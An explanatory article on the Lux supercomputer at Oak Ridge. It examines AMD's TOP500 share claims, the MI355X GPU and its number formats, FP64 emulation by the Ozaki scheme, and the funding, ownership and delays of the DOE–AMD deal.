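TOP500's processor statistics do not have this problem because they sort machines by CPU maker, and each machine normally has CPUs from only one company. In June, Intel had 53.2 percent of the machines, AMD 38.4 percent and Nvidia's Grace 5.2 percent. These shares total 96.8 percent, and the remaining 16 machines use CPUs from Fujitsu, the Chinese designers and others.

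If Nvidia's own 81 percent replaces the 5.2 percent for Grace, the three shares add up to about 172 percent. AMD's total of 191 machines and Nvidia's of about 405 add up to about 596 on a list of 500, so at least 96 or so machines must be in both.

The same thing happens with new machines. Capacity credited AMD with more of June's new machines than any other chip company, with 18 of the 44. Nvidia put its own share at 90 percent, or about 40 machines. AMD can therefore lead only if the count covers just CPUs, or at least leaves out Nvidia's networking.

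### Counting machines and counting speed

All of these are system shares, which count every machine equally regardless of its speed. El Capitan is more than 600 times as fast as the machine in 500th place, but each adds one to its vendor's total. A vendor's performance share, its part of the combined HPL speed of all 500 machines, can be very different.

Two of AMD's 202 machines, El Capitan and Frontier, together reach 3.162 exaflop/s, about 16 percent of the list's combined 19.57. Adding HPC7, HPC6, LUMI, Lux and Tuolumne brings the total to 5.02 exaflop/s, or nearly 26 percent. These seven machines are little more than 1 percent of the systems on the list, and all have AMD GPUs as well as AMD CPUs. Each of the other 195 must reach at least 2.857 petaflop/s to be on the list, so AMD's share of performance is at least 28 percent. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, since few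 of the 195 can be that slow.

Another "over 40 percent" figure refers to speed. In June, TOP500 credited AMD with more than 40 percent of the top ten's combined HPL performance. The four AMD machines in that group reach 4.21 of 9.86 exaflop/s, or 43 percent. The top ten did not change in November, so the figure still holds. It covers only those ten machines and is unrelated to the 14 percent rise in the headline.

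System share and performance share can move in opposite directions. From November 2025 to June 2026, AMD's count rose from 177 machines to 191, while its share of the top ten's combined speed fell from about 52 percent to 43. AMD gained a very large machine, HPC7, but LineShine, which uses no AMD chips, entered the list with nearly four times HPC7's speed. El Capitan and Frontier are no slower than they were in November 2025, but their share of the whole list's speed has fallen from about 21 percent then to 16 percent now.

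Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, argues that shares of total capacity are the ones that matter, "because flops, like tokens, are money". There is a strong case for measuring capacity, because a count of machines gives a billion-dollar national project the same weight as a modest university cluster. Morgan also leaves out machines at cloud and telecom companies, mostly in China, arguing that they do no real scientific computing. This presumably excludes CTyun HPC.

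System share does have one advantage, in that it reflects the choices of many buyers, while performance share depends heavily on a few very large purchases. The US Department of Energy owns two of AMD's four machines in the top ten, and Eni owns the other two. If either customer had chosen another supplier, AMD's performance share would have been several points lower and its system share less than half a point lower.

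Calculating performance shares also requires deciding how to credit machines that combine chips from different makers. Eagle's 561.2 petaflop/s, for instance, could go to either Intel or Nvidia. A ranking by CPU maker would give it all to Intel, although Nvidia's chips did most of the arithmetic. A ranking by GPU maker avoids this. In November 2025, The Next Platform found that Nvidia's GPUs accounted for 51.3 percent of the combined peak speed (not measured HPL speed) of machines with accelerators, AMD's for 37.8 percent and Intel's for 10.9 percent. Machines with accelerators supplied 86 percent of the whole list's peak, so those with AMD GPUs had about a third of it, though only 32 machines had AMD GPUs half a year later.

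AMD's share also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. NVIDIA said in June that its machines on the list had more than twice the AI training throughput of all other platforms combined, or over two thirds of the total. Such figures depend on low-precision arithmetic, which HPL does not measure. AMD's position is much stronger in 64-bit work, where the full performance of El Capitan and Frontier counts.

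AMD led November's new machines in number but probably not in combined speed. According to 东方财富网, the 28 new machines together reach about 1 exaflop/s. HANGANG, which uses Nvidia chips, supplies about a third of that, and Lux supplies 22 percent. Lux adds 0.2 percentage points to AMD's share of systems and 1.1 points to its share of performance. A machine one seventy-seventh as fast would have added the same 0.2 points to its share of systems.

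## Lux's hardware and its speed in different number formats

Lux gets its speed from about 4,000 AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs. AMD launched the chip in June 2025, mainly for AI, and designed it to do low-precision arithmetic much faster than 64-bit arithmetic. OLCF therefore rates Lux at 317 petaflop/s for simulations and 40 exaflop/s, more than a hundred times as much, for running AI models.

### From the chip to the machine

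Each MI355X has 288 GB of memory and can read it at up to 8 terabytes a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*, that is 1.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's competing B200 has, at the same reading speed. The extra memory lets a single chip hold a larger AI model. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up a little over 200 GB in 4-bit form, so it would fit on one MI355X but not on one B200.

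According to AMD's white paper, each GPU has eight pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, stacked on two larger pieces that handle memory and communication. Each of the eight has 36 compute units, of which 32 are active, for a total of 256 active units per GPU. Leaving some units inactive lets AMD sell chips that have a few faulty ones.

The chip draws up to 1,400 watts and needs liquid cooling. AMD also sells an air-cooled version, the MI350X, with a limit of 1,000 watts. According to heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*, the air-cooled chip is only about 9 percent slower in theory. Liquid cooling mainly saves space, since eight GPUs fit into a server half as tall.

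Each liquid-cooled HPE ProLiant Compute XD685 server in Lux has eight GPUs and AMD EPYC CPUs, according to HPE's announcement in Channel Post MEA's *HPE to Build Next-generation Supercomputer "Discovery" and AI cluster "Lux"*. A similar test node in *KOSMOS* (2026), a paper on AI training software, had two 64-core AMD CPUs for its eight GPUs. The GPUs in a node can together draw 11.2 kilowatts. AMD specifies 2.1 litres of coolant a minute for each GPU, at 43 °C. By a rough calculation, the coolant would warm by about ten degrees as it passed through a GPU at full power.

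Every GPU also has its own network port, which carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. The network combines AMD's Pensando hardware with Ultra Ethernet, a version of Ethernet for AI and scientific computing. A GPU can read 8,000 gigabytes a second from its own memory, but it can receive only about 540 from the other seven GPUs in its node and 50 from the rest of the machine. Programmers therefore try to keep the data a GPU needs most often in its own memory, and to send results across the network while the next calculation is running.

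Each node has more than 24 terabytes of solid-state drives, or about 12 petabytes across the whole machine. Lux and Frontier also share Orion, a file system of more than 600 petabytes. OLCF suggests running a simulation on Frontier, writing the results to Orion, and then training an AI model on them with Lux.

Supercomputer centres usually run jobs from a queue. A user asks for, say, 100 nodes for six hours, and a program such as Slurm starts the job when enough nodes are free and takes them back when the time is up. Lux has both Slurm and Kubernetes, which cloud companies use to keep services running. Kubernetes suits AI models that must be available at any time to answer questions or read data from a laboratory instrument, because these jobs have no set end. OLCF plans to adjust the number of nodes assigned to Slurm and Kubernetes as demand changes.

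The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) calls Lux an "SI+HPC" supercomputer in its headline for the November list. HPC is high-performance computing, which here means modelling and simulation. SI stands for "super intelligence" (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026), but here it only means AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the older term. OLCF used "AI+HPC" in an earlier version of its Lux page and listed the same specifications, so the new name does not reflect any change in the machine.

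### Deriving the headline speeds

Each GPU is rated at 78.6 teraflop/s (trillion operations a second) in FP64. This is the product of its 256 compute units, the 128 FP64 operations each unit can do per clock cycle, and the clock's top speed of 2.4 billion cycles a second.

Dividing Lux's 317 petaflop/s by 78.6 teraflop/s per GPU gives about 4,033 GPUs. With eight GPUs per node, only 504 nodes, or 4,032 GPUs, would give a total that rounds to 317. But OLCF lists the GPU's speed as 78 teraflop/s, and if it used that figure to calculate the total, Lux has 508 nodes and 4,064 GPUs. Both counts fit the official "500+ nodes" and "4,000+ GPUs".

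Lux's listed total memory supports a count of roughly 4,000 GPUs but doesn't show whether there are 504 nodes or 508. At 288 GB each, 4,032 GPUs have 1.16 petabytes, while OLCF lists 1.1. OLCF may have dropped the last digit or counted in binary units, which grow by steps of 1,024 instead of 1,000 and give 1.107. The calculations below use 4,032 GPUs.

AMD rates the MI355X at 5 petaflop/s in FP8 and 10.1 petaflop/s in FP4. Lux's 4,032 GPUs therefore total just over 20 exaflop/s in FP8 and just over 40 exaflop/s in FP4, which are its other two published speeds.

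These ratings are fairly conservative. AMD also lists 10.1 petaflop/s for FP8 with "structured sparsity", a technique in which half the numbers in one of the matrices are zero and the chip skips them. The white paper uses this higher rate to put a rack of 128 MI355X GPUs at 1.28 exaflop/s in FP8. By the same standard, Lux would be rated at about 40 exaflop/s in FP8, so a fair comparison with another machine needs figures that leave out sparsity for both.

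The number of GPUs also allows a rough guess at Lux's energy efficiency. At their limit of 1,400 watts each, the GPUs would draw about 5.6 megawatts. At that power throughout the HPL run, Lux would reach at most 39 gigaflops per watt, compared with 60.9 for El Capitan. Chips often draw less than their limit, so the true figure could be higher, but Lux is unlikely to rank near the top of the Green500.

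### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number has a one-bit sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. In binary, 6.5 is 1.101 × 2². Nearly every number written this way has a 1 before the point, so the computer stores only the 101 after it as the mantissa. FP64 has 52 mantissa bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits. FP4 has one mantissa bit, so it keeps only the first binary digit after the point and rounds 6.5 to 1.1 × 2², or 6.

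The table shows how each format divides its bits, along with the rated speeds for matrix arithmetic. Every format also has one sign bit.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | One MI355X | 4,032 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 78.6 teraflop/s | 317 petaflop/s |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 157.3 teraflop/s | 634 petaflop/s |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 petaflop/s | 10 exaflop/s |
| FP8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | 5.0 petaflop/s | 20 exaflop/s |
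| FP6 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 2 | 10.1 petaflop/s | 41 exaflop/s |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 10.1 petaflop/s | 41 exaflop/s |

FP8 comes in two versions. AMD recommends the one with more exponent bits for training, where values vary more widely in size, and the one with more mantissa bits for running a finished model.

The MI355X computes faster with shorter numbers for two reasons. They take up less memory, so the chip can fetch sixteen FP4 numbers in the time it takes to fetch one FP64 number. They also need much smaller circuits, because the work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, as in long multiplication. But the chip is 128 times as fast in FP4 as in FP64, and the length of the numbers accounts directly for only a factor of 16. The rest depends on how much silicon AMD gave to each format. The biggest jump is between FP32 and FP16, where halving the length makes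 the chip 16 times as fast.

### What FP4 loses

With four bits there are only sixteen possible patterns. In FP4 they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and for the same values with a minus sign. Every other number has to move to the nearest of these. Here is what happens to the sum 1.2 + 2.4 + 4.9:

| Format | 1.2 becomes | 2.4 becomes | 4.9 becomes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
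| FP8 (3 mantissa bits) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 8.75 |
| FP4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The FP8 sum is wrong by 3 percent and the FP4 sum by 18 percent. FP64 has errors too, but only around the sixteenth digit. The FP8 and FP4 figures assume that the chip adds the rounded numbers in a longer format, as GPUs normally do. If the result also had to be stored in FP4, even 7 could not be represented exactly.

The MI355X uses a version called MXFP4 to cover larger and smaller numbers. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor, which is always a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 600, for example, the factor would normally be 128, and 600 becomes 4 × 128, or 512. The smallest value above zero is then 64, and anything below 32 becomes zero, so one unusually large number can cause smaller numbers in its block to be rounded to zero.

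AI models tolerate rounding errors well. Running a trained model, known as inference, consists mostly of adding up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel out. The final step is often choosing the next word, and small errors do not change the choice if the best candidate scores well above the others.

Training is more sensitive to rounding because each step changes a parameter only slightly. Suppose a parameter is 2 and every step should add 0.1. The nearest FP4 value to 2.1 is 2, so the parameter never changes. Developers usually avoid this by keeping an accurate copy of the parameters in a longer format and using short numbers only for the large multiplications. OLCF accordingly lists Lux's FP8 speed for training and its FP4 speed for inference.

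Many simulations have the same problem but no such easy remedy. A climate model adds small changes to large quantities millions of times, and each step starts from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up. Other simulations subtract two nearly equal numbers, which removes the leading digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error. Some simulations run well in 32 bits, but hardly any could run entirely in 8 or 4. For a physicist running such a simulation, the relevant figure for comparing Lux with other machines is its 317 petaflop/s, not the 40 exaflop/s.

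### Rated speed and measured speed

All these ratings are maximum speeds, and actual speeds often fall further short of them in the newest formats. *HipKittens* (2025), a paper on software for AMD's GPUs, tested FP6 multiplication of matrices with 8,192 or 16,384 rows and columns on the MI350X and MI355X. FP6 is rated at twice the speed of FP8, but the paper's FP6 program ran only about as fast as its FP8 program, although it was faster than AMD's own FP6 software.

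Part of the reason was that each thread of the program needed four instructions to load a block of FP6 numbers, the same as for a block of FP8 numbers, so the shorter format saved nothing in loading. The team calls these results preliminary and notes that AMD had not yet optimized its own FP6 code. Better software may well close much of the gap. Still, the result is a good reason to be cautious about the 40 exaflop/s figure, since the chip has the same rated speed in FP4 as in FP6.

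Lux came closer to its 64-bit rating, reaching about 70 percent of it on HPL. For AI, AMD claimed at launch that the MI355X delivers up to 30 percent more throughput than Nvidia's B200 and up to 40 percent more throughput per dollar. heise online points out that the second claim also requires a lower price. If both figures describe the same test, the AMD system would have to be about 7 percent cheaper.

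### AMD's trade of FP64 for AI

The MI355X is about half as fast at FP64 matrix arithmetic as the MI300X, AMD's previous-generation chip. AMD's white paper lists 78.6 teraflop/s for the MI355X and 163.4 for the MI300X. FP8 speed rose from 2.6 petaflop/s on the MI300X to 5 on the MI355X. AMD says it used the extra transistors from a better manufacturing process to double the circuits for numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

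The cut affects some programs far more than others. A GPU also has vector circuits, which handle lists of numbers and do most of the calculations in programs without large matrix multiplications. Their FP64 speed fell by only 4 percent, from 81.7 to 78.6 teraflop/s. HPL is affected more because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication. If Lux had 4,032 MI300X chips running at the same share of their peak speed as its current chips, it would reach about 459 petaflop/s and place ninth on the list. That estimate is probably too high, since faster circuits are harder to keep supplied with data and power.

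heise online's headline accuses AMD of sacrificing classic computing power for AI. That is fair for matrix arithmetic, but Nvidia has gone much further. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, put the FP64 speed of Nvidia's B200 at 40 teraflop/s and that of the B300 at just 1.3. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 33. But Nvidia also advertises 200 teraflop/s for Rubin in FP64 matrix multiplication, which it achieves by emulation, building each 64-bit result out of many low-precision operations.

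Chipmakers will fill their GPUs with low-precision circuits because AI companies buy most of the GPUs. If emulation can produce 64-bit results on those circuits, separate FP64 circuits are partly a waste of silicon. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) also cites earlier work in which emulation did more arithmetic per watt than native FP64 hardware. Supporters add that most scientific programs spend their time waiting for memory, so slower FP64 circuits would hardly affect them.

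AMD already uses emulation for TF32, a number format for AI. The MI300X had circuits for TF32, but the MI355X replaces them with software that uses 16-bit arithmetic. The dispute is over whether emulation can also work for FP64.

### How the Ozaki scheme works

The usual method of emulation is the Ozaki scheme, which has two versions. Ozaki I resembles long multiplication. A person can work out 47 × 36 using only single-digit multiplication by splitting the numbers into 40 + 7 and 30 + 6, multiplying each part of one by each part of the other, and adding the four products (1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42 = 1,692). The computer similarly splits every number in the two matrices into slices short enough for the 8-bit circuits. Full FP64 accuracy takes seven or eight slices, and therefore up to 64 matrix multiplications in place of one, though the program can skip those too small to affect the result.

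Ozaki II multiplies numbers using their remainders. To multiply 47 by 36, it can use the divisors 11, 13 and 17. Dividing both numbers by 11 leaves 3 and 3, whose product is 9. Dividing them by 13 leaves 8 and 10, whose product, 80, leaves 2 when divided by 13. Dividing them by 17 leaves 13 and 2, whose product, 26, leaves 9 when divided by 17. The only number below 2,431 (11 × 13 × 17) that leaves the remainders 9, 2 and 9 is 1,692, which is 47 × 36. This takes three small multiplications instead of four, and the saving grows with the length of the numbers. For FP64 accuracy, Ozaki II needs 15 or 16 divisors and one matrix multiplication for each. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends both versions to 4-bit circuits.

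Emulation gives every matrix multiplication roughly 64-bit accuracy, so a program that uses it does not need the final correction step used by the solver in HPL-MxP. The rest of the program can stay the same.

### Accuracy, speed and memory

Świrydowicz and colleagues, who all work for AMD, tested how closely emulation matches native FP64. They multiplied 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, including some where tiny changes in the input cause huge changes in the output. With enough slices or divisors, the emulated results stayed close to the native ones in every case.

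They then found a test that Ozaki II fails. They multiplied each column of one matrix by a random power of two, between 2⁻ᵐ and 2ᵐ, and divided the matching row of the other matrix by the same number. This leaves the exact product unchanged, and native FP64 gave the same answer every time. The emulated answers lost accuracy even at modest values of m and were badly wrong from about m = 34. Ozaki II uses a single scale factor to turn each row of the first matrix into whole numbers, so entries much smaller than the largest one in their row lose digits.

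A range of 2³⁴ in each direction is extreme, but a careless choice of units can produce about half that exponent. A program that stores pressures of 100,000 pascals next to lengths of a millionth of a metre has numbers that differ by a factor of 10¹¹, which corresponds to an m of about 18. Supporters of emulation reasonably answer that the software can check the range and use more slices when necessary. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy* proposes extensions of the Ozaki scheme meant to guarantee FP64 accuracy. Extra slices take extra time, though, so the speed would depend on the data.

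Even in ideal conditions, emulating FP64 speeds up the MI355X less than it speeds up Nvidia's chips. The MI355X is about 64 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers as with FP64, and Ozaki II needs 16 multiplications, so emulation can be at most four times as fast as native arithmetic. The same calculation gives a limit of seven times for the B200 and, using FP8, 641 times for the B300, mainly because the B300's native FP64 is so slow.

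In practice the programs also have to split the matrices and reassemble the results. On the MI355X and the B200, emulation with 8-bit whole numbers was faster than native FP64 only for matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns. On the GB300, which pairs B300 GPUs with an Nvidia CPU, it never reached the older B200's native FP64 speed. The FP8 version reached that speed, but only from 8,192 rows, and it needed almost twice as much extra memory.

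Memory use may be the most serious practical drawback of emulation. Three matrices with 40,960 rows and columns (two to multiply and one for the result) take up 37.5 GB. Ozaki II with 16 divisors needs another 83 GB of working space, which roughly triples the total. The B200 ran out of memory in this test. The MI355X has enough, but scientists often choose the largest problem that fits in memory, and emulation could force them to use a smaller one.

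### How much science emulation could cover

AMD's main objection is that most scientific programs do not multiply large dense matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 47 workloads from eleven programs on the MI350X and MI355X, including simulations of heat, fluids, molecules and neutrons. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing. That figure may be too low, because the eleven programs are a small sample, mostly of benchmarks and simplified versions of real codes, and none covers quantum chemistry, where dense matrices are common. But the basic point is convincing, because the Ozaki scheme speeds up only matrix multiplication.

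The paper also disputes the claim that slow FP64 circuits do no harm because programs are waiting for memory anyway. Whether a program waits depends on how many operations it does for each byte it reads. The MI355X can do 78.6 trillion FP64 operations and read 8 trillion bytes per second, so a program waits for memory if it does fewer than about ten operations per byte. On Rubin, which has faster memory and slower FP64, the threshold is only 1.5. Of the 131 pieces of code in the study, about 50 wait for memory on the MI355X but would be limited by arithmetic on Rubin. On AMD's own MI455X, which can do only 5 trillion FP64 operations per second, about 100 would be. AMD's staff have an interest in the outcome of such a study, but this result counts against the MI455X even more than against Nvidia's Rubin.

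However, a program that hits a new limit is not necessarily slower. The table shows the highest FP64 speed each chip could reach in theory, which is its rated speed or its memory speed times the operations per byte, whichever is lower.

| Operations per byte | MI355X (teraflop/s) | Rubin (teraflop/s) | MI455X (teraflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (as in HPCG) | 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 22 | 5 |
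| 3 | 24 | 33 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 78.6 | 33 | 5 |

At three operations per byte, Rubin is limited by its arithmetic speed but is still faster than the MI355X, which overtakes it only above about four operations per byte. Native FP64 therefore matters most for programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each number without multiplying large matrices. For large matrix multiplications, Rubin's 200 teraflop/s of emulated FP64 would beat both AMD chips. For programs like HPCG, fast memory matters far more than fast FP64.

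### Emulation and the TOP500

HPL spends most of its time multiplying matrices, so emulation could change the TOP500 considerably. A machine with 4,032 Rubin GPUs would have a peak of 133 petaflop/s with native FP64, less than half of Lux's, and 806 petaflop/s with emulation.

HPL's rules require 64-bit arithmetic but do not mention emulation. Supporters of emulation can argue that each matrix multiplication returns a 64-bit result, and that an accurate run would pass the same test as any other. Critics can answer that HPL counts 64-bit operations, few of which the chip's circuits would have performed. Both readings are plausible, but allowing emulated runs without a label would make new results hard to compare with three decades of old ones. Lux's score is well below the machine's native peak, so there is no reason to suspect emulation from the score.

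The gain on a machine like Lux might be small anyway. HPL multiplies long, narrow strips of the matrix. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that the speed of emulation depends on the dimension the two multiplied matrices share, which in HPL is the width of the strip. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) tested AMD's HPL-MxP program with strips 2,560 columns wide, but emulation on the MI355X became worthwhile only at 4,096. Wider strips are possible, but they make the GPUs wait longer for the elimination steps.

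AMD promises "full native FP64 precision" for Discovery, the future Oak Ridge flagship, which will use the MI430X GPU. OLCF expects delivery in 2028. AMD's promise doesn't specify a speed, so the MI430X could return to the MI300X's 163.4 teraflop/s or be closer to the MI355X's 78.6. Killian (2026) reports in *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More* that AMD launched the MI400 family in July. The MI430X is for simulation and the MI455X is for AI, while the MI355X does both in Lux.

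## How Lux was paid for and built

The US Department of Energy normally buys a big supercomputer by publishing its requirements and inviting companies to bid. For Frontier, it asked for bids in April 2018. In May 2019 it announced a contract worth more than $600 million with Cray, a supercomputer maker that HPE bought later that year, with AMD supplying the chips. AMD had not finished designing those chips, so part of the money paid for development. Frontier entered the TOP500 three years later, in first place. The government buys or leases a machine like this and controls all of its computing time.

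OLCF describes Lux as a public-private partnership in which AMD is "co-investing with DOE". The department announced Lux and Discovery together on 27 October 2025. In AMD's announcement (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright calls Lux the first example of "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships" and describes Discovery as part of "a competitive procurement process". This implies that Lux did not go through the same kind of competition, though neither the department nor AMD explained in the announcement how they reached the deal.

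The department also used an open request for a project at Oak Ridge that was separate from Lux. According to FedScoop's *Energy reveals plans for two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge*, it had invited proposals earlier the same month to build and maintain AI data centres there, with their own power supply.

### The billion dollars

Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) described the deal as a $1 billion partnership between the United States and AMD. More than a year later, Roach described Lux as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal. AMD says the two machines will together represent $1 billion of "private and public funding" once both are fully deployed. The figure therefore includes Discovery, which is not due until 2028 and is led by HPE, not AMD.

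The partners have not disclosed how the $1 billion is split between Lux and Discovery, or between public and private money. The department did not respond when Marshall (2025) asked how much of the total it would cover, according to *DOE inks $1B supercomputer deal to shape energy sector*. EuroHPC was more open about the price of Lumi-AI, a European machine that also uses AMD chips, which Kelly (2026) reports in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*.

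Lux probably accounts for the smaller part of the billion dollars. If each of its roughly 4,000 GPUs cost between $40,000 and $80,000, including a share of the servers and network, the hardware would cost about $160 million to $320 million, though that per-GPU range is only an assumption. Most of the billion would then be for Discovery, which is plausible because its predecessor cost more than $600 million.

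Sources are hard to reconcile on who paid for Lux's hardware. A DOE official told Reuters that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital spending, and both sides would share the computing power. Taken literally, that means the companies paid for the hardware. But OLCF refers to "DOE's investment in Lux". Both statements could be true if the department's investment consists of the building, electricity and staff, but it could also include money for the hardware.

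The official was describing both machines, whereas Wright applied the new approach only to Lux. If Wright's version is right and the government is buying Discovery in the usual way, private money is a fairly small part of the billion. Even if AMD and its partners paid for all of Lux's hardware, their share would be at most about a third, based on the rough estimate above.

### Who owns Lux and who gets its time

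Lux is a DOE machine in the sense that it stands in a national laboratory and OLCF operates it for the department, but neither OLCF nor AMD says in its descriptions of Lux who legally owns it. The official's statement that the companies "provide the machines" could mean that AMD still owns the hardware, leases it to the department, or has handed it over. Ownership will matter most when the GPUs are out of date and someone has to decide whether to replace, sell or remove them.

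OLCF puts Lux's capacity at 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one node working for one hour. Half goes to the Genesis Mission and half is for paying users, and each half is equivalent to 200 nodes working all year. If all 504 nodes ran without a break, Lux would supply about 4.4 million node-hours, so OLCF is counting on 79 percent of that. The rest presumably allows for maintenance, gaps in the queue and the nodes that run permanent services.

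AMD has a claim to a large share of the paid half of the time on Lux. It will use this time for development and testing, and will offer some of it to public or private sector partners. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) doesn't specify how much. OLCF had already published the same half-and-half split on its page before Lux was running.

AMD appears to pay for the time it uses itself. OLCF describes the whole half as "paid access", at the rate that DOE's research facilities charge for proprietary work. One supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such machines also understands that AMD will buy time from the laboratory on some sort of cost-recovery basis, meaning that the price would cover the laboratory's costs without a profit. The partners have not published the terms.

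Even if the account is right, it is unclear whether those payments are AMD's co-investment or come on top of it. The government got a very good deal if AMD supplied the hardware and also pays to use it, but if the payments are the investment, AMD is more like a big customer with guaranteed access.

Half of Lux's time comes to 14 million GPU-hours a year. At an illustrative rate of $2 per GPU-hour, that time would be worth $28 million a year, or $140 million over five years. This is close to the low estimate of what the hardware cost, so a modest change in the rate could change whether the arrangement favors the public or AMD.

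### Oracle's role

In October 2025, AMD named Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, Oracle's cloud business, as a co-developer of Lux alongside Oak Ridge, HPE and AMD itself. Mahesh Thiagarajan, who runs that business, promised "sovereign, high-performance AI infrastructure" to support the work. OLCF announced that Lux would "leverage the Oracle Cloud Infrastructure" but did not explain what Oracle would supply.

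The same specialist noticed that descriptions of Lux stopped mentioning Oracle around early 2026. AMD did not mention Oracle in its summer 2026 statement about Lux, and OLCF's current page for the machine doesn't either. The laboratory's release of 16 November, whose opening Targeted News Service reproduces, credits "ORNL, AMD and HPE". However, the original announcements that mention Oracle are still online, and the laboratory's updated version of its release still has one sentence about the company.

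The partners gave no public reason for leaving Oracle out of these later documents. Oracle may have left the project or taken a smaller role, or its software may have become unnecessary. In 2025, HPE described Lux as a "multi-tenant cloud-like platform" (Channel Post MEA reprinted the release), meaning one on which many customers run separate jobs side by side, as on a commercial cloud. OLCF now provides something similar with Kubernetes and runs the machine itself. The October release ends with a disclaimer that Oracle's product plans are "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality".

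### Was Lux "rapidly deployed"?

According to the November release, the three remaining partners "have rapidly deployed" Lux. ORNL's page about the programme, *The Genesis Mission*, lists the machine under the words "Rapid AI deployment for national priorities".

Lux was late by the partners' own schedule. AMD and the laboratory announced it for early 2026, and Reuters reported that it would come online within six months, by 27 April. In the summer, AMD's captions still described Lux as under construction, and the company now expected funded projects to start in October. StorageNewsletter reprinted that statement on 28 July as *AMD AAI 2026* (2026), and StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* repeated the October date. Lux entered the TOP500 on 16 November, more than six months after the April deadline, and Amir reported it live on 20 November.

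Lux was still under construction in July, so it was not deployed in early 2026 in any useful sense. The partners could have meant only that the hardware would arrive by then. For Discovery, they give separate dates for delivery and for the start of user operations, about a year apart. AMD gave the October date without explaining what had happened to the earlier one. On its page, OLCF still promises Lux "within the next six months" in a picture caption, next to text that describes it as running.

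Lux was faster than Frontier, however. It first appeared on the list 385 days after it was announced, roughly a third of the time Frontier took from the announcement of its contract (about 37 months). Marshall reported that DOE's stated aim was to cut the time needed to bring new machines online from "years to months". Lux arguably met that aim, but only barely, since it took nearly 13 months.

The comparison favors Lux, because Frontier was a much harder project. Frontier entered the list at 1,102 petaflop/s, five times Lux's speed, and used chips that did not exist when the department signed the contract. Lux used standard HPE servers and a GPU that AMD had launched four months before the announcement. Frontier's three years leave out the year of bidding before the contract, but Lux's 385 days also leave out the private talks that led to the deal, and the length of those talks is not public.

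In October 2025, when the deployment of Lux was still a plan, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Reuters that it was the fastest deployment of a computer of that size she had seen. Lux was planned to be running in six months, but it took twice as long.

DOE announced Lux about a month before it launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, so "first Genesis Mission supercomputer" describes a role the department gave the machine after ordering it.

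### Discovery

The billion-dollar figure also covers Discovery, which is almost certainly the more expensive machine. HPE will build it on its new Cray GX5000 platform, with AMD's "Venice" CPUs and MI430X GPUs. AMD expects Oak Ridge to receive it in 2028 and users to start work in 2029. That is more than three years after the announcement, about as long as Frontier took.

Lux was quicker than Discovery partly because it used chips that were already on sale, while Discovery needed chips that AMD had not yet released. The department announced both machines on the same day, for the same laboratory and with the same two main suppliers, but it used a new kind of contract for Lux and a competition for Discovery. The new contract may have saved some time, but Discovery could not have arrived in 2026 under any contract, because its processors weren't ready. A fair test of the partnership model would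 compare Lux with an ordinary purchase of existing chips, and neither Frontier nor Discovery is one.

No speed figure for Discovery is public. OLCF promises "significantly greater performance than Frontier" in every part of the system. The laboratory's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Reuters that the gains would be enormous but that it was too early to predict them. AMD says Discovery will do more work than Frontier while using a similar amount of energy. Frontier's listed speed and efficiency imply that it draws about 25 megawatts on HPL, so Discovery will probably draw a similar amount.

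The design gives unusual priority to moving data, which is sensible because memory and network speed limit many scientific programs more than arithmetic does. AMD's slogan, "Bandwidth Everywhere", covers the memory, the connections inside each node and the network between nodes. The storage will use DAOS, open-source software that keeps data as separate objects on solid-state drives instead of as files in a conventional file system. DAOS works well for the many small, scattered reads common in AI training. AMD also promises that programs written for Frontier will be easy to transfer.

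Lux is a modest part of this plan. It gives Oak Ridge AI capacity two or three years before the flagship Discovery system opens, and it lets AMD look for software faults on about 4,000 GPUs in one network before Discovery arrives. Finding those faults early may be a large part of why AMD invested, although the company hasn't said so.

### "Sovereign AI factory"

In its October 2025 announcement, AMD, the seller, called Lux the country's "first dedicated AI Factory for science, energy, and national security" and described both machines as "sovereign" infrastructure. A neutral description of Lux would be "a government-hosted AI cluster", and it is unclear how much AMD's grander name adds to that.

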